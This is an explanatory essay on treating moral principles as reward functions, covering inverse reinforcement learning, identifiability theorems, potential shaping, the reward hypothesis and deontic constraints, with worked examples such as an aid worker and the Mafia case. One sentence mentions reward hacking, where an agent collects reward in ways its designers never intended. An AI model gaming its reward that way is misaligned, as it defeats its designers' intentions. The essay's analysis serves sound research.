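# Where the reward-function analogy for moral principles breaks down

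## What does it mean to treat a moral principle as a reward function?

A moral principle is a general claim about how to act, for example that people should keep their promises, or that they should produce as much happiness as they can. It implies that particular acts are required, permitted or wrong, and it identifies what makes these verdicts true. Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to reach a goal. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns one real number to each action in each situation, and the agent acts to make the sum of these numbers as large as possible. Someone who treats a moral principle as a reward function supposes that the numbers can be chosen so that an agent maximising their sum would do what the principle requires.

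Treating moral principles as reward functions is attractive partly because ethics and computer science face the same kind of puzzle. Several moral principles can agree about every case anyone has considered, so the verdicts alone cannot settle which principle is true. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Computer scientists who try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour also find that many reward functions fit, and they have theorems about how much the behaviour leaves open. If moral principles are enough like reward functions, those theorems also apply to ethics.

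### A robot, its rewards and the reverse problem

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) models an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. One example, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot has two *states*, high battery and low battery. Its *actions* are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one and, when the battery is low, to recharge. The result of an action is partly random. For example, searching on a low battery may drain it completely, and then someone has to rescue the robot. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the possible results depend only on the present state and action. The reward function gives the robot 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue.

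A *policy* is a rule saying which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a policy. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, in which later rewards count for less according to a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose each search brings in two cans and γ is 0.9. A robot that searches twice, recharges and then searches again has a return of 2 + 1.8 + 0 + 1.46, or about 5.26. Since outcomes are uncertain, the agent maximises the expected return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Recharging earns nothing by itself, but the optimal policy can include it because it prevents rescues and makes later searches safe.

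*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Suppose an observer knows how the battery works and sees the robot search whenever the battery is high and recharge whenever it is low. If a penalty of 3 for each rescue makes this policy optimal, so does a penalty of 30, because a robot that always recharges in time never incurs it, and a larger penalty can only make the alternatives worse. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* adds the degenerate case of a reward function that is zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. Identifiability is the extent to which the data single out one reward function, and here they do not.

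### Rawls's version of the reverse problem

Half a century earlier, John Rawls set moral philosophy a similar task in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). His data are the "considered judgments" of "competent" judges. A competent judge has at least ordinary intelligence and knowledge, is open to argument and alert to their own biases, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were the judge's own. Such a person's judgment counts only if they have nothing to fear or gain from the decision, have looked into the facts and heard the people concerned, and feel certain. Other competent judges must agree about similar cases. The case must be an actual conflict of interests, which excludes invented ones such as the runaway trolleys of later moral philosophy. The judge must also not have reached the judgment by consciously applying an ethical principle, because a judgment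 derived from a principle can't fairly test it.

In Rawls's account, a considered judgement is a verdict, without reasons, that one interest takes precedence over competing ones given the facts of the case. The philosopher then looks for an "explication", a set of principles that a competent person could apply to the same cases to reach the same judgements. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a very similar task, with actions in place of judgements and a numerical reward function in place of principles.

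| In ethics | In inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| a case, with its facts and the acts open to the agent | a state, with the actions available in it |
| a verdict on the case | the action that an observer sees in the state |
| a moral principle that fits the verdicts | a reward function that makes the behaviour optimal |
| underdetermination: incompatible principles fit the same verdicts | non-identifiability: different reward functions fit the same behaviour |

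Each row is an imperfect match. A verdict can be that several acts are permitted, or that an act nobody performed would have been wrong, but an observed action gives neither kind of information. The match is weakest in the row for principles. Rawls wants as few principles as possible and sees no gain in having a separate one for each case, but a reward function can consist of a separate rule for each case. Given any set of verdicts that picks out one required act in each state, we can assign a reward of 1 to that act and 0 to all the others. An agent that always does the required act then collects the highest available reward at every step, so its policy is optimal, whatever the verdicts were. This reward function fits the verdicts perfectly but only restates them. If a moral principle is supposed to explain why an act is required, a reward function does not do that just by fitting the verdicts.

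Rawls also allows principles to correct the data. One of his four tests of a principle is whether people come to think a judgement of theirs mistaken when they notice that the principle conflicts with it. His example is that we often blame people for traits they could not have changed by choosing to, and withdraw the blame when someone points this out. IRL as Ng and Russell define it assumes that the behaviour is already optimal, so it cannot treat any of it as mistaken. Ng and Russell also offer IRL partly as a way to find the reward function that a natural system is optimising, while Rawls insists that an explication is not a theory of what caused anyone's judgements. So if two reward functions fit an animal's behaviour equally well, there may still be a fact about which one the animal has, but if two principles fit our judgements equally well, Rawls asks which is more reasonable, and no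 further fact about our psychology would settle that.

### Cake or Death

In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) take the comparison literally. They suppose that there is one "true" ethical utility function, which an artificial agent ought to maximise but cannot observe. The agent must infer it from people's answers, feedback or demonstrations, and Abel and colleagues expect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to supply some of the methods. They model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (MDP), in which part of the state is hidden, and treat the correct morality as one of the hidden facts about the world.

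Abel and colleagues take their first example, Cake or Death, from Stuart Armstrong. An agent thinks it equally likely that baking people cakes is ethical and that killing people is. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion who knows which is ethical. Baking is worth 1 if baking is ethical, killing is worth 3 if killing is ethical, and everything else is worth 0. The expected value is ½ × 1 = 0.5 for baking at once, ½ × 3 = 1.5 for killing at once, and ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 for asking first and then acting on the answer. The optimal policy is to ask, which Abel and colleagues call sensible.

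If the companion is out, the agent kills three people, since 1.5 is more than 0.5. This result depends on two assumptions made without argument: that each killing counts for as much on one hypothesis as a cake does on the other, and that killing people scores zero if killing turns out to be wrong. If wrongly killing the three people scored −10 instead, killing at once would be worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 10 = −3.5. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021) raises the same difficulty for serious ethical theories. One can write each theory as a reward function and add the functions up, weighted by how much one believes each theory, but only if they share a scale. It is often unclear where that scale would come from.

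Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, see one merit in the proposal. If a reward function stands for morality, an act is morally right in a definite sense when it belongs to a policy that is optimal under that function. But in this sense killing three people is right in one of the example's states, which they find very odd as a moral theory. They also object that the agent's policy is "sensible" only because it maximises expected reward, which has little to do with whether the policy is moral. The second objection seems too strong, because the only reward in the example is the moral one, and a person who does not know what morality requires has good reason to ask. The first is stronger, because nothing in the definition of an MDP separates a moral reward function from a monstrous one, so the moral content has to come from whoever chooses the rewards.

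Knoks and Slavkovik also have a more general worry. There can be several reasons of different kinds for and against a single act, such as a promise to meet a friend for dinner and a child drowning on the way. A reward is one number, with no record of what went into it, and they doubt that reasons can always be added up. A related problem is that much of ordinary morality concerns how things are done, whereas Sutton and Barto's textbook advises designers to use rewards to convey what they want done, not how. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, may capture them and lose the game.

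Later work has looked for ways to avoid choosing the rewards by hand. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) recommends using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on the behaviour of moral exemplars, so that developers need not turn their moral intentions into a formula. Knoks and Slavkovik describe a similar experiment by Noothigattu and colleagues with the video game Pac-Man. The game awards 200 points for eating a frightened ghost. From demonstrations of the desired play, in which the ghosts go uneaten, IRL recovered a weight of about −0.97 for eating them. Knoks and Slavkovik complain that the recovered rewards combine the aims of the game with the intended prohibition, so no part of them represents morality alone. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) still treats turning obligations into rewards as a challenge, in part because of reward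 hacking, where an agent collects reward in a way its designers never intended.

### When does a goal have a reward function?

All these proposals rest on the reward hypothesis, a conjecture that the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Sutton has since discussed the hypothesis with the philosopher Julia Haas, and Taha writes in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* that they agreed it has a fundamental role in moral thinking. If the hypothesis held without exception, and if following a moral principle counts as having a goal, every moral principle would have a reward function.

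*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) represents a goal as a preference ordering over prospects. A prospect is either a history, which is a finite sequence of observations and actions, or a gamble among histories. For a moral principle, "preferred" means "morally better". The paper proves that a preference ordering comes from a reward function if and only if it meets five conditions.

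1. Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is as good as the other, so a judge who thinks a just sentence neither better nor worse than a merciful one, and not equally good either, breaks the condition.
2. Transitivity: if telling a painful truth is at least as good as keeping silent, and keeping silent is at least as good as telling a kind lie, then the truth is at least as good as the lie.
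3. Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, leaves their ranking as it was, so a doctor who thinks it equally good to give the only kidney to Ann or to Bob cannot think it better still to toss a coin.
4. Continuity: if three prospects run from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one, so nobody can hold that a small convenience is worth having but never worth any risk, however tiny, of an innocent person's death.
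5. Timing, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1, and so can never reverse their order, although a promise seems to do just that, since coming to dinner is better than staying away after a promise to come and worse after a promise to stay away.

The first four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of modern utility theory. Together they guarantee a number u for each whole history, such that one gamble is better than another exactly when its expected u is higher. One could already define a "reward" at this point, as the change in u that each new step brings, but it would depend on everything that had happened before. The fifth condition breaks u into steps that stand on their own. For a first step t followed by a history h,

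u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where r is the reward function and the discount factor γ may vary from step to step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had reached a similar formula from a condition they call memorylessness: in comparing two futures, one may ignore the past.

Before any of the five assumptions, Bowling and colleagues assume that policies are ranked only by the histories they produce, so two policies that yield the same histories with the same probabilities are equally good. This rules out thinking worse of a man because he would have betrayed his friends under pressure, if the pressure never came.

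One of these conditions, independence, seems to conflict with Rawls's principles of justice. Where two people have equal claims to a good that cannot be divided, he requires an impartial method of choosing between them, such as seeing who draws the highest card. If the only outcomes are that Ann gets the good and that Bob gets it, then requiring the draw means ranking a gamble above two equally good results, which independence rules out. One could reply that "Ann gets it after a fair draw" is a different outcome from "Ann gets it", just as dinner with a promise outstanding is a different step from dinner without one. But this reply changes the description of the case to suit the reward function. David Abel, one of the three who had modelled Cake or Death as a partially observable MDP, took a more guarded view eight years later. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho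 and Harutyunyan warn that whoever writes down a reward function forces the goal to obey all five conditions, and should ask whether that is appropriate. Their main example is completeness, which leaves no room for values, such as happiness and justice, that may have no common measure.

When the conditions hold, the theorem's second half bears on underdetermination. The ordering determines the discount factors, and it determines the rewards up to a choice of unit, so the only way to change them is to multiply them all by the same positive number. This result requires the entire ordering, including how the agent ranks every gamble between every pair of histories, but an observer who watches the can-collecting robot sees only two actions, one for each state of its battery.

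## What do the identifiability theorems prove?

An observer who sees one action in each state learns only that, for this agent, no other action would have been better there. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell turn this into a set of inequalities. They let the reward depend on the state alone. Write V(s) for the expected return from state s onwards when the agent keeps to its policy π. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state s and for every alternative action a,

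E[V(s′) | s, π(s)] ≥ E[V(s′) | s, a],

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the expected value. In words, the chosen action leads on average to a state at least as good as any other action would. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the inequalities in a few lines. An optimal action maximises the present reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and since the present reward is the same for every action, it drops out of the comparison.

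V is a weighted sum of the rewards, so any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, as is the sum of any two solutions. A reward function that is zero everywhere is also a solution, because every inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0.

A small example shows how much this leaves open. An aid worker at a depot can stay there or set out with food for a village. On the road, the worker can deliver the food or abandon the trip. Staying, delivering and abandoning each end the story. Let the rewards attach to acts, and let γ be 0.9. If an observer sees the worker set out and deliver, and assumes that this is optimal, two things follow:

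r(deliver) ≥ r(abandon)

r(set out) + 0.9 · r(deliver) ≥ r(stay)

Only the two inequalities constrain the reward. Reward A, which gives 9 for delivering and 0 for everything else, satisfies both. So does a reward that gives 100 for setting out and 1 for delivering, even though it makes hardly any difference to that reward whether the food arrives.

Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, which a computer can find efficiently. The rule is convenient, but the behaviour gives no reason to believe its answer. If the agent's real reward function made it nearly indifferent between two actions, the rule would get that wrong.

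### What an agent's mistakes reveal

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch obtain a sharper result by studying an agent whose behaviour is partly random in a known way. The agent receives its rewards plus λ times the entropy of its choices. Entropy measures randomness, and is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when it is equally likely to take any of them. The agent takes better actions more often, but it has some chance of taking any given action. As λ falls towards zero, it becomes an ordinary reward maximiser.

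Let f(s,a) be the reward for action a in state s. Let v(s) be the most that the agent can expect from s onwards, counting both rewards and the bonus for randomness. The optimal policy then takes action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp( [f(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s)] / λ ).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward function:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Someone who watches for long enough can estimate π and the transition probabilities as closely as they like, but they never see v. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour places no constraint on v. For any function v, the formula yields exactly one reward function, and an agent with that reward function has v as its value function and π as its optimal policy. The proof shows that the largest gap between v and the agent's value function is at most γ times itself, so it must be zero.

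Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state.

Suppose the aid worker's reward function is A and λ is 3. On the road, the worker delivers with probability 0.953 and abandons with probability 0.047, so the odds of delivering are about 20 to 1. The observer can multiply the logarithm of the odds by λ to get 3 × log 20.1 = 9. Because the worker occasionally fails, the observer can infer that delivering is better than abandoning by exactly 9, whereas from a faultless worker the observer could infer only that delivering is at least as good.

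They do not show whether the rewards for delivering and abandoning are 9 and 0 or 0 and −9. In the formula, λ log π is about −0.15 for delivering and −9.15 for abandoning. If being on the road has a value v of 9.15, the rewards are 9 and 0, as in reward A. If v is 0.15, they are 0 and −9, and the reward for setting out rises from 0 to 8.1 to offset the lower value of being on the road. This second solution, reward B, gives 8.1 for setting out, 0 for delivering, −9 for abandoning and, as before, 0 for staying.

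All the information about reward amounts comes from the agent's errors. The observer must know λ to use it, because doubling λ and all the rewards together leaves the behaviour unchanged. If moral agents were like this, a person who never did wrong would reveal less about the relative weight of their reasons than a person who sometimes did wrong, provided the second person did wrong less often when more was at stake.

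### Potential shaping

The step from reward A to reward B is an example of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, with Φ = 0 wherever the story ends. Then add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from a state s to a state s′. Over a history that runs through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

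[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every course of action that starts from s₀ therefore changes in value by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

For the aid worker, let the road have a potential of 9 and let the depot and the end have potentials of 0. Setting out then earns 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1. Delivering earns 9 + 0 − 9 = 0, and abandoning earns 0 + 0 − 9 = −9. These are the rewards in B. The returns are the same under both:

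| Course of action | Return under reward A | Return under reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Set out, then abandon | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 8.1 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0 |
| Set out, then deliver | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 8.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 8.1 |

The optimal policy under both reward functions is to set out and deliver the food. But if we read them as moral principles, they seem to disagree. On A, only the food's arrival matters. On B, the arrival doesn't matter at all, but taking on the task is admirable and deserting it is terrible. Nothing the worker does on this trip could show which principle they accept.

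Cao and colleagues' formula has the same form, with v in place of −Φ. So when the randomness is known, the reward functions that fit the behaviour are exactly the shaped versions of λ log π(a|s), which is what the formula gives when v is zero everywhere. This reward function scores each act by how often the agent does it. Like a reward of 1 for each required act and 0 for the rest, it fits the behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain it. An agent with this reward function would have no reason to look ahead, since all states would be equally valuable. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent.

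The ambiguity is wider when the agent is faultless. The reward function that gives 100 for setting out and 1 for delivering is not a shaped version of A, because shaping would have kept the difference of 9 between delivering and abandoning.

### A second environment

Suppose the observer can watch an agent with the same reward function act in two environments that have the same states and actions but different transition probabilities or discount factors. The formula holds in each environment, with a different policy and a different v. Both versions must give the same f, so there is one equation for each state-action pair, nk in all. The unknowns are the 2n values of the two v functions. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, either no single reward function fits both policies or the policies determine it up to a constant added to every reward. The constant doesn't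 affect behaviour, because it changes the value of every policy equally.

"Enough" here means that no revisions to the state values in the two environments, other than by a constant, would change the reward function in the same way. According to Cao and colleagues, two environments are typically sufficient.

This seems to conflict with Ng, Harada and Russell's proof that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. The aid worker example shows how both can be true. Suppose there is useful work at the depot, so that staying is worth 6 under both rewards. The trip is worth 8.1 under both, so the worker should still go. Now suppose that floods end half of all trips before the worker gets onto the road. Under reward A, setting out is then worth ½ × 0.9 × 9 = 4.05, so the worker should stay, but under reward B it earns 8.1 whether or not there is a flood, so the worker should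 go. Observing the worker's choice in the flood season would therefore distinguish A from B.

But perhaps B gives its 8.1 for reaching the road. In that case the floods halve it to 4.05, and the worker should stay, as under A.

Shaping still works in this second version because the additions cancel along each history, and a new environment changes only how probable each history is. In the first version, the reward for setting out includes an average, γE[Φ(s′)], calculated from the old probabilities. When the probabilities change, this average stays the same, so it no longer cancels. Changing the discount factor stops the additions from cancelling in both versions. At γ = 0.5, for example, the trip without floods is worth 4.5 under A and 8.1 under B.

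The two-environment theorem therefore assumes that the reward for an act in a given state doesn't depend on what the act leads to. A moral principle may or may not satisfy this assumption. Under one principle, an attempt might count even if it fails, while under another, only the progress made might count. New circumstances can distinguish the first kind of principle, but not the second, from a principle under which only delivery counts.

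Even with the first kind, the floods don't fully determine the reward function. Adding 5 to the rewards for both staying and setting out changes no choice in either season, because the worker never comes back to the depot. The theorem's condition excludes pairs of environments like these.

Letting rewards depend on the next state also makes it harder to predict behaviour in new circumstances. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, whatever the agent's true reward function and whatever the new environment, another reward function fits the agent's behaviour in the old environment equally well. We can choose this function to give any expected reward we like, in the new environment, to each act whose outcome probabilities have changed. Before the floods, for example, setting out always led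 to the road, so everything the worker did then fits a reward of −1,000 for being caught in a flood as well as it fits a reward of +1,000.

### Rewards for states alone

One way to remove shaping is to restrict what a reward may depend on. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to rewards that depend only on the state. They imagine a person who has the same background reward function θ in every task, covering such things as staying healthy and "not violating moral and legal principles". Each task adds its own reward function, which the observer knows, and the person acts optimally for the sum of the two.

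Amin and colleagues show that two background reward functions, θ and θ′, lead to the same optimal policies in all possible tasks only if they differ by a constant. Suppose they differ by more than that, and a task's own reward is −θ′. Someone with θ′ has a total reward of zero everywhere and is indifferent between all policies. Someone with θ has a total reward of θ − θ′, which is higher in some states than in others, so they would rather move permanently from a worse state to a better one than stay where they are.

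If the observer may choose the tasks, they can estimate θ by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible values. Suppose a state is worth an unknown amount between −1 and 1 to the person, who can stay in it or move to a reference state worth 0. If the person stays, the amount is at least 0. The observer then sets a task that subtracts 0.5 from the state's worth. If the person now leaves, the amount is at most 0.5. Each demonstration halves the range, so ten of them reduce its width from 2 to about 0.002. The observer can do this for all the states at once.

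No such guarantee exists if someone else chooses the tasks, because the same task may come up every time. Amin and colleagues still prove a limit on the number of serious mistakes a learner will make in predicting what the person would do. With d unknown rewards and a tolerance of ε, the limit grows in proportion to d² log(d/ε). A learner can become a good predictor without ever finding out what the person values. Rawls's judges are in a similar position, because they consider only actual conflicts of interest and do not choose which ones arise. A philosopher who invents cases to separate two principles, however, is choosing the tasks.

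State rewards can even be identifiable in a single environment. Cao and colleagues give the condition for environments where each action has only one possible result in a given state. Two states are linked if there is a state from which the agent can move to either, because the agent's choices there show how it compares them. Behaviour fixes the rewards up to a constant if and only if chains of these links connect all the states. Cao and colleagues also show that an observed policy may not fit any state reward function, because such a function has only n numbers to account for n(k − 1) facts about behaviour. Restricting rewards to states is also a moral assumption, since it makes a lie and a truth that lead to the same state equally good.

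A deadline can also make rewards identifiable. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues, consider an agent with a limited number of steps, a reward function that stays the same throughout, and a known reward at the end. At the last step the agent has no later steps to consider, so its choices show how the acts available in each state compare. Its choices at earlier steps show how the states compare with each other. Together, these choices identify the rewards up to a constant, provided the agent can reach every state by the last step and has sufficiently varied routes through them.

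### Other kinds of data

Besides actions, people's comparisons of whole courses of events, or parts of them, are evidence about a reward function. For each of many kinds of data, Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to the reward function would leave the data unchanged. They assume unlimited data from one environment and let rewards depend on the next state. In the table, a complete history begins at a starting state and never ends, and a fragment is any finite piece of a history. Noisy comparisons come from a judge who sometimes prefers the worse of two histories, but does so less often the more the histories differ in return.

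| Data | Changes to the reward function that fit the same data |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| How often a partly random agent takes each action | Potential shaping; moving reward between the possible results of an act without changing its average |
| Exact returns of complete histories | Potential shaping with zero potential in the starting states |
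| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Potential shaping with the same potential in all starting states |
| Preferences between gambles on complete histories | As in the row above, and a change of unit |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | None |

Noisy comparisons of fragments identify the reward function completely, except for rewards for steps that cannot occur, which remain undetermined in every row. These comparisons work because shaping cancels only over a complete history. If a history stops after n steps, γⁿΦ(sₙ) is left over. For example, a judge could be asked whether setting out, considered alone, is better than nothing. Setting out scores 0 under reward A and 8.1 under reward B, so the judge's answers distinguish two reward functions that no behaviour on the original trip could distinguish. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues leaves only the unit undetermined for the same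 reason, since their ordering includes histories of every finite length, down to a single step.

It is doubtful whether people can make the comparisons the theorem requires. Someone who approves of setting out may be thinking of the delivery that usually follows, in which case they are not judging the fragment itself.

Noise matters here, as it did for actions. A judge who never errs gives only an order, and in some environments any stretching of the scale that preserves the order and the zero point fits the judgments equally well. We might learn that delivering the food is better than turning back, but not whether it is worth a one-in-ten risk of losing the truck. The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on the errors following the assumed formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues accept that real people rarely fit such models. There is further ambiguity if the observer doesn't know how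 rational the agent is, or if the agent must also keep some expected total cost under a limit.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is for. Skalse and colleagues call it harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. By this test, most of the data in the table are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the environment they came from. An engineer who wants a robot to deliver food in that environment can therefore use A or B. The choice between them still matters to a philosopher who wants to know why the food should be delivered, and the test doesn't provide a way to make it.

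### Beyond finite lists of states

Most of these theorems concern finite lists of states and actions, but the ambiguity also arises without that simplification. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) allows very general spaces of states and actions, including continuous quantities such as position or speed, and considers a partly random agent that acts for a fixed number of steps. It shows that two reward functions produce the same distribution of histories if and only if they differ by potential shaping together with changes to the rewards of situations that arise with probability zero. Those situations are the same for all agents of this type, since none of them ever rules out an action completely.

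Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also measure the error that comes from having too few demonstrations. They take reward functions that are weighted sums of known features, as a moral theory might weigh harm against dishonesty, and estimate the weights from n demonstrations. The squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so a hundred times as many demonstrations reduce the error itself to about a tenth. Their measure of error ignores any change in the weights that would leave behaviour unchanged. If two sets of weights differ only by potential shaping, they fit equally well however many demonstrations there are.

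## Can a reward function forbid an act?

The identifiability theorems apply to a moral principle only if some reward function matches its verdicts. Prohibitions seem likely to fail this condition, because an agent that maximises reward weighs every consideration against every other, whereas a prohibition seems to rule out an act regardless of what it would achieve.

Howard gives a typical case in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*. The Mafia will certainly kill five innocent strangers unless you kill a sixth, and killing the sixth will certainly stop them. Many people think you must not kill the sixth. If they are right, there is a deontic constraint on killing, a prohibition that holds even when breaking it would prevent more acts of the same kind.

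The fact that killing is terrible doesn't explain the constraint, because the worse killings are, the more reason there is to prefer one to five. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this point in 1974 by imagining a "utilitarianism of rights", a theory on which everyone should minimise the total number of rights violations. On that theory, you should kill the sixth stranger. Nozick proposed instead that rights are "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of fewer violations.

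Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, finds "a distinct air of paradox" in views of this kind. If you accept that a goal is desirable, and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, it seems rational to take that option, other things being equal. Defenders of the constraint presumably agree that fewer killings would be desirable, yet they forbid the option that leads to fewer.

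### A penalty on one's own act

A reward function can handle the Mafia case. A Markov decision process (MDP) separates the agent's actions from everything else that happens, so the Mafia's killings are events in the environment. Suppose each killing by the agent carries a penalty of 10, each killing by anyone else carries a penalty of 1, and delays don't matter. The total penalty is then 10 for killing the sixth stranger and 5 for refraining, so the agent refrains.

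This agent would still kill one person to prevent eleven killings. Someone who thinks that no number of prevented killings could justify this can raise the penalty. If all the other rewards lie between −M and M at each step, they can change the return by at most 2M/(1 − γ), so any larger penalty outweighs them. That holds as long as outcomes are certain and the choice does not affect whether the agent itself kills again later.

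The penalty is an example of a general method called consequentializing. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if its outcome is best, and to consequentialize a moral theory is to rewrite it in that form without changing its verdicts. James Dreier described the method in 1993. Whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant are counted among its consequences, so if promises matter, a broken promise is a bad consequence. Jennie Louise defended a similar strategy in 2004, and Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argued that it works for any plausible theory. The rewritten theory is then deontically equivalent to the original, meaning that both give the same verdicts in every case.

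For constraints, the recipe needs more than a generous notion of consequences. Howard repeats an argument of Mark Schroeder's about three people, Hans, Franz and Jens, each of whom could kill someone to stop the other two from killing. Write H for the outcome in which only Hans kills, J&F for the one in which Jens and Franz both do, and so on, and let > mean "is better than". If Hans must not kill, then J&F > H. If Jens must not kill, then H&F > J. But an extra killing always makes things worse, so H > H&F and J > J&F. Together these give

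J&F > H > H&F > J > J&F,

and J&F is better than itself. No single ranking can contain the constraint for everybody.

The usual solution is to give each agent a separate ranking of outcomes, so that killings by Hans are especially bad in Hans's ranking. Critics reply that we have no ordinary understanding of "better relative to Hans". We do understand "better for Hans", but a theory on which Hans should pursue what is better for him would be a form of egoism. Howard thinks one ranking can serve everyone if it compares outcomes as the agent conceives them, because "I kill" can then be worse than "Franz kills" no matter who is thinking it. An MDP is already defined from the agent's point of view, since it has only one agent and everyone else is part of the environment.

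### Brown's three conditions

*Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) proves that the recipe does not work for every theory. If it did, consequentialism would be empty. In Brown's model, a choice consists of an agent and a finite set of possible worlds, one for each act the agent could perform. A moral theory marks some of the worlds in each set as right. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds on which the right worlds in every choice are the ones ranked highest. Brown shows that a theory has such a ranking if and only if it meets three conditions.

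Agent neutrality requires that the right choices from any set of worlds be the same for everyone. A constraint on killing violates this. If the choice is between a world where only you kill and a world where only I kill, I should choose the first and you should choose the second.

The no-moral-dilemmas condition requires every choice to include at least one morally right option. A theory on which violating someone's right is always wrong fails this condition if an agent can ever face a choice where every option violates someone's right.

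Dominance requires that if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is wrong in every choice that includes x. Brown's example of a theory that violates it is a form of satisficing, the view that an act need only be good enough. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being that the best alternative would. When the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the cut-off falls to 80, and the option worth 80 becomes right even though the option worth 100 is still available.

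The proof constructs the ranking from choices between two worlds. Call y at least as good as x if y is right when only x and y are available. Since there are no dilemmas, one of any two worlds is at least as good as the other. To show that the ranking is transitive, suppose instead that y is at least as good as x, and z at least as good as y, but z is worse than x. Now consider a choice among all three. By dominance z is wrong, because x is available and better. If y were right, dominance would also make z wrong when only y and z are available. But z is right in that choice, so y must be wrong. By the same reasoning x is wrong, which leaves no right option and so violates the second condition. Similar steps show that in larger sets the right worlds are the highest-ranked ones, and agent neutrality makes the ranking the same for everyone.

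A single agent's reward function does not meet the first of these conditions, agent neutrality, because it ranks outcomes for that agent only. Brown does not accept that dropping this condition saves consequentialism. If every agent has its own ranking, comparisons between your outcomes and mine affect nobody's choices, so we can change them freely. Many rankings then fit the same theory, and there is no single good that everyone ought to maximise. This is hardly an objection to the comparison with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), where many reward functions also fit the same behaviour.

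A reward function still meets the other two conditions. When the agent has finitely many actions, at least one has the highest expected return, so a reward function cannot represent a dilemma. It also obeys dominance, as long as a history earns the same reward whatever else the agent could have done.

A reward function must also satisfy what Brown calls atomism, a requirement he deliberately leaves out. Under atomism, the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, just as a return is the discounted sum of separate rewards. G. E. Moore warned moral philosophers against assuming that values add up this way, since two things may each be good yet bad in combination. So a theory may satisfy all three of Brown's conditions and still have no reward function.

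### Why should my own killing be worse?

Setting the agent's killings at 10 and other people's at 1 gives the right verdict about the Mafia, but Emet (2010), in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, thinks nothing could justify the difference. He assumes that the worse an outcome is, the more it deserves our disfavour. If my murdering John is worse relative to me than George's murdering him, then it deserves more disfavour from me, which Emet finds self-centred. He points out that we do not think this way about good deeds. Someone who insisted on helping a stranger when another person was about to help slightly better would seem to want the glory.

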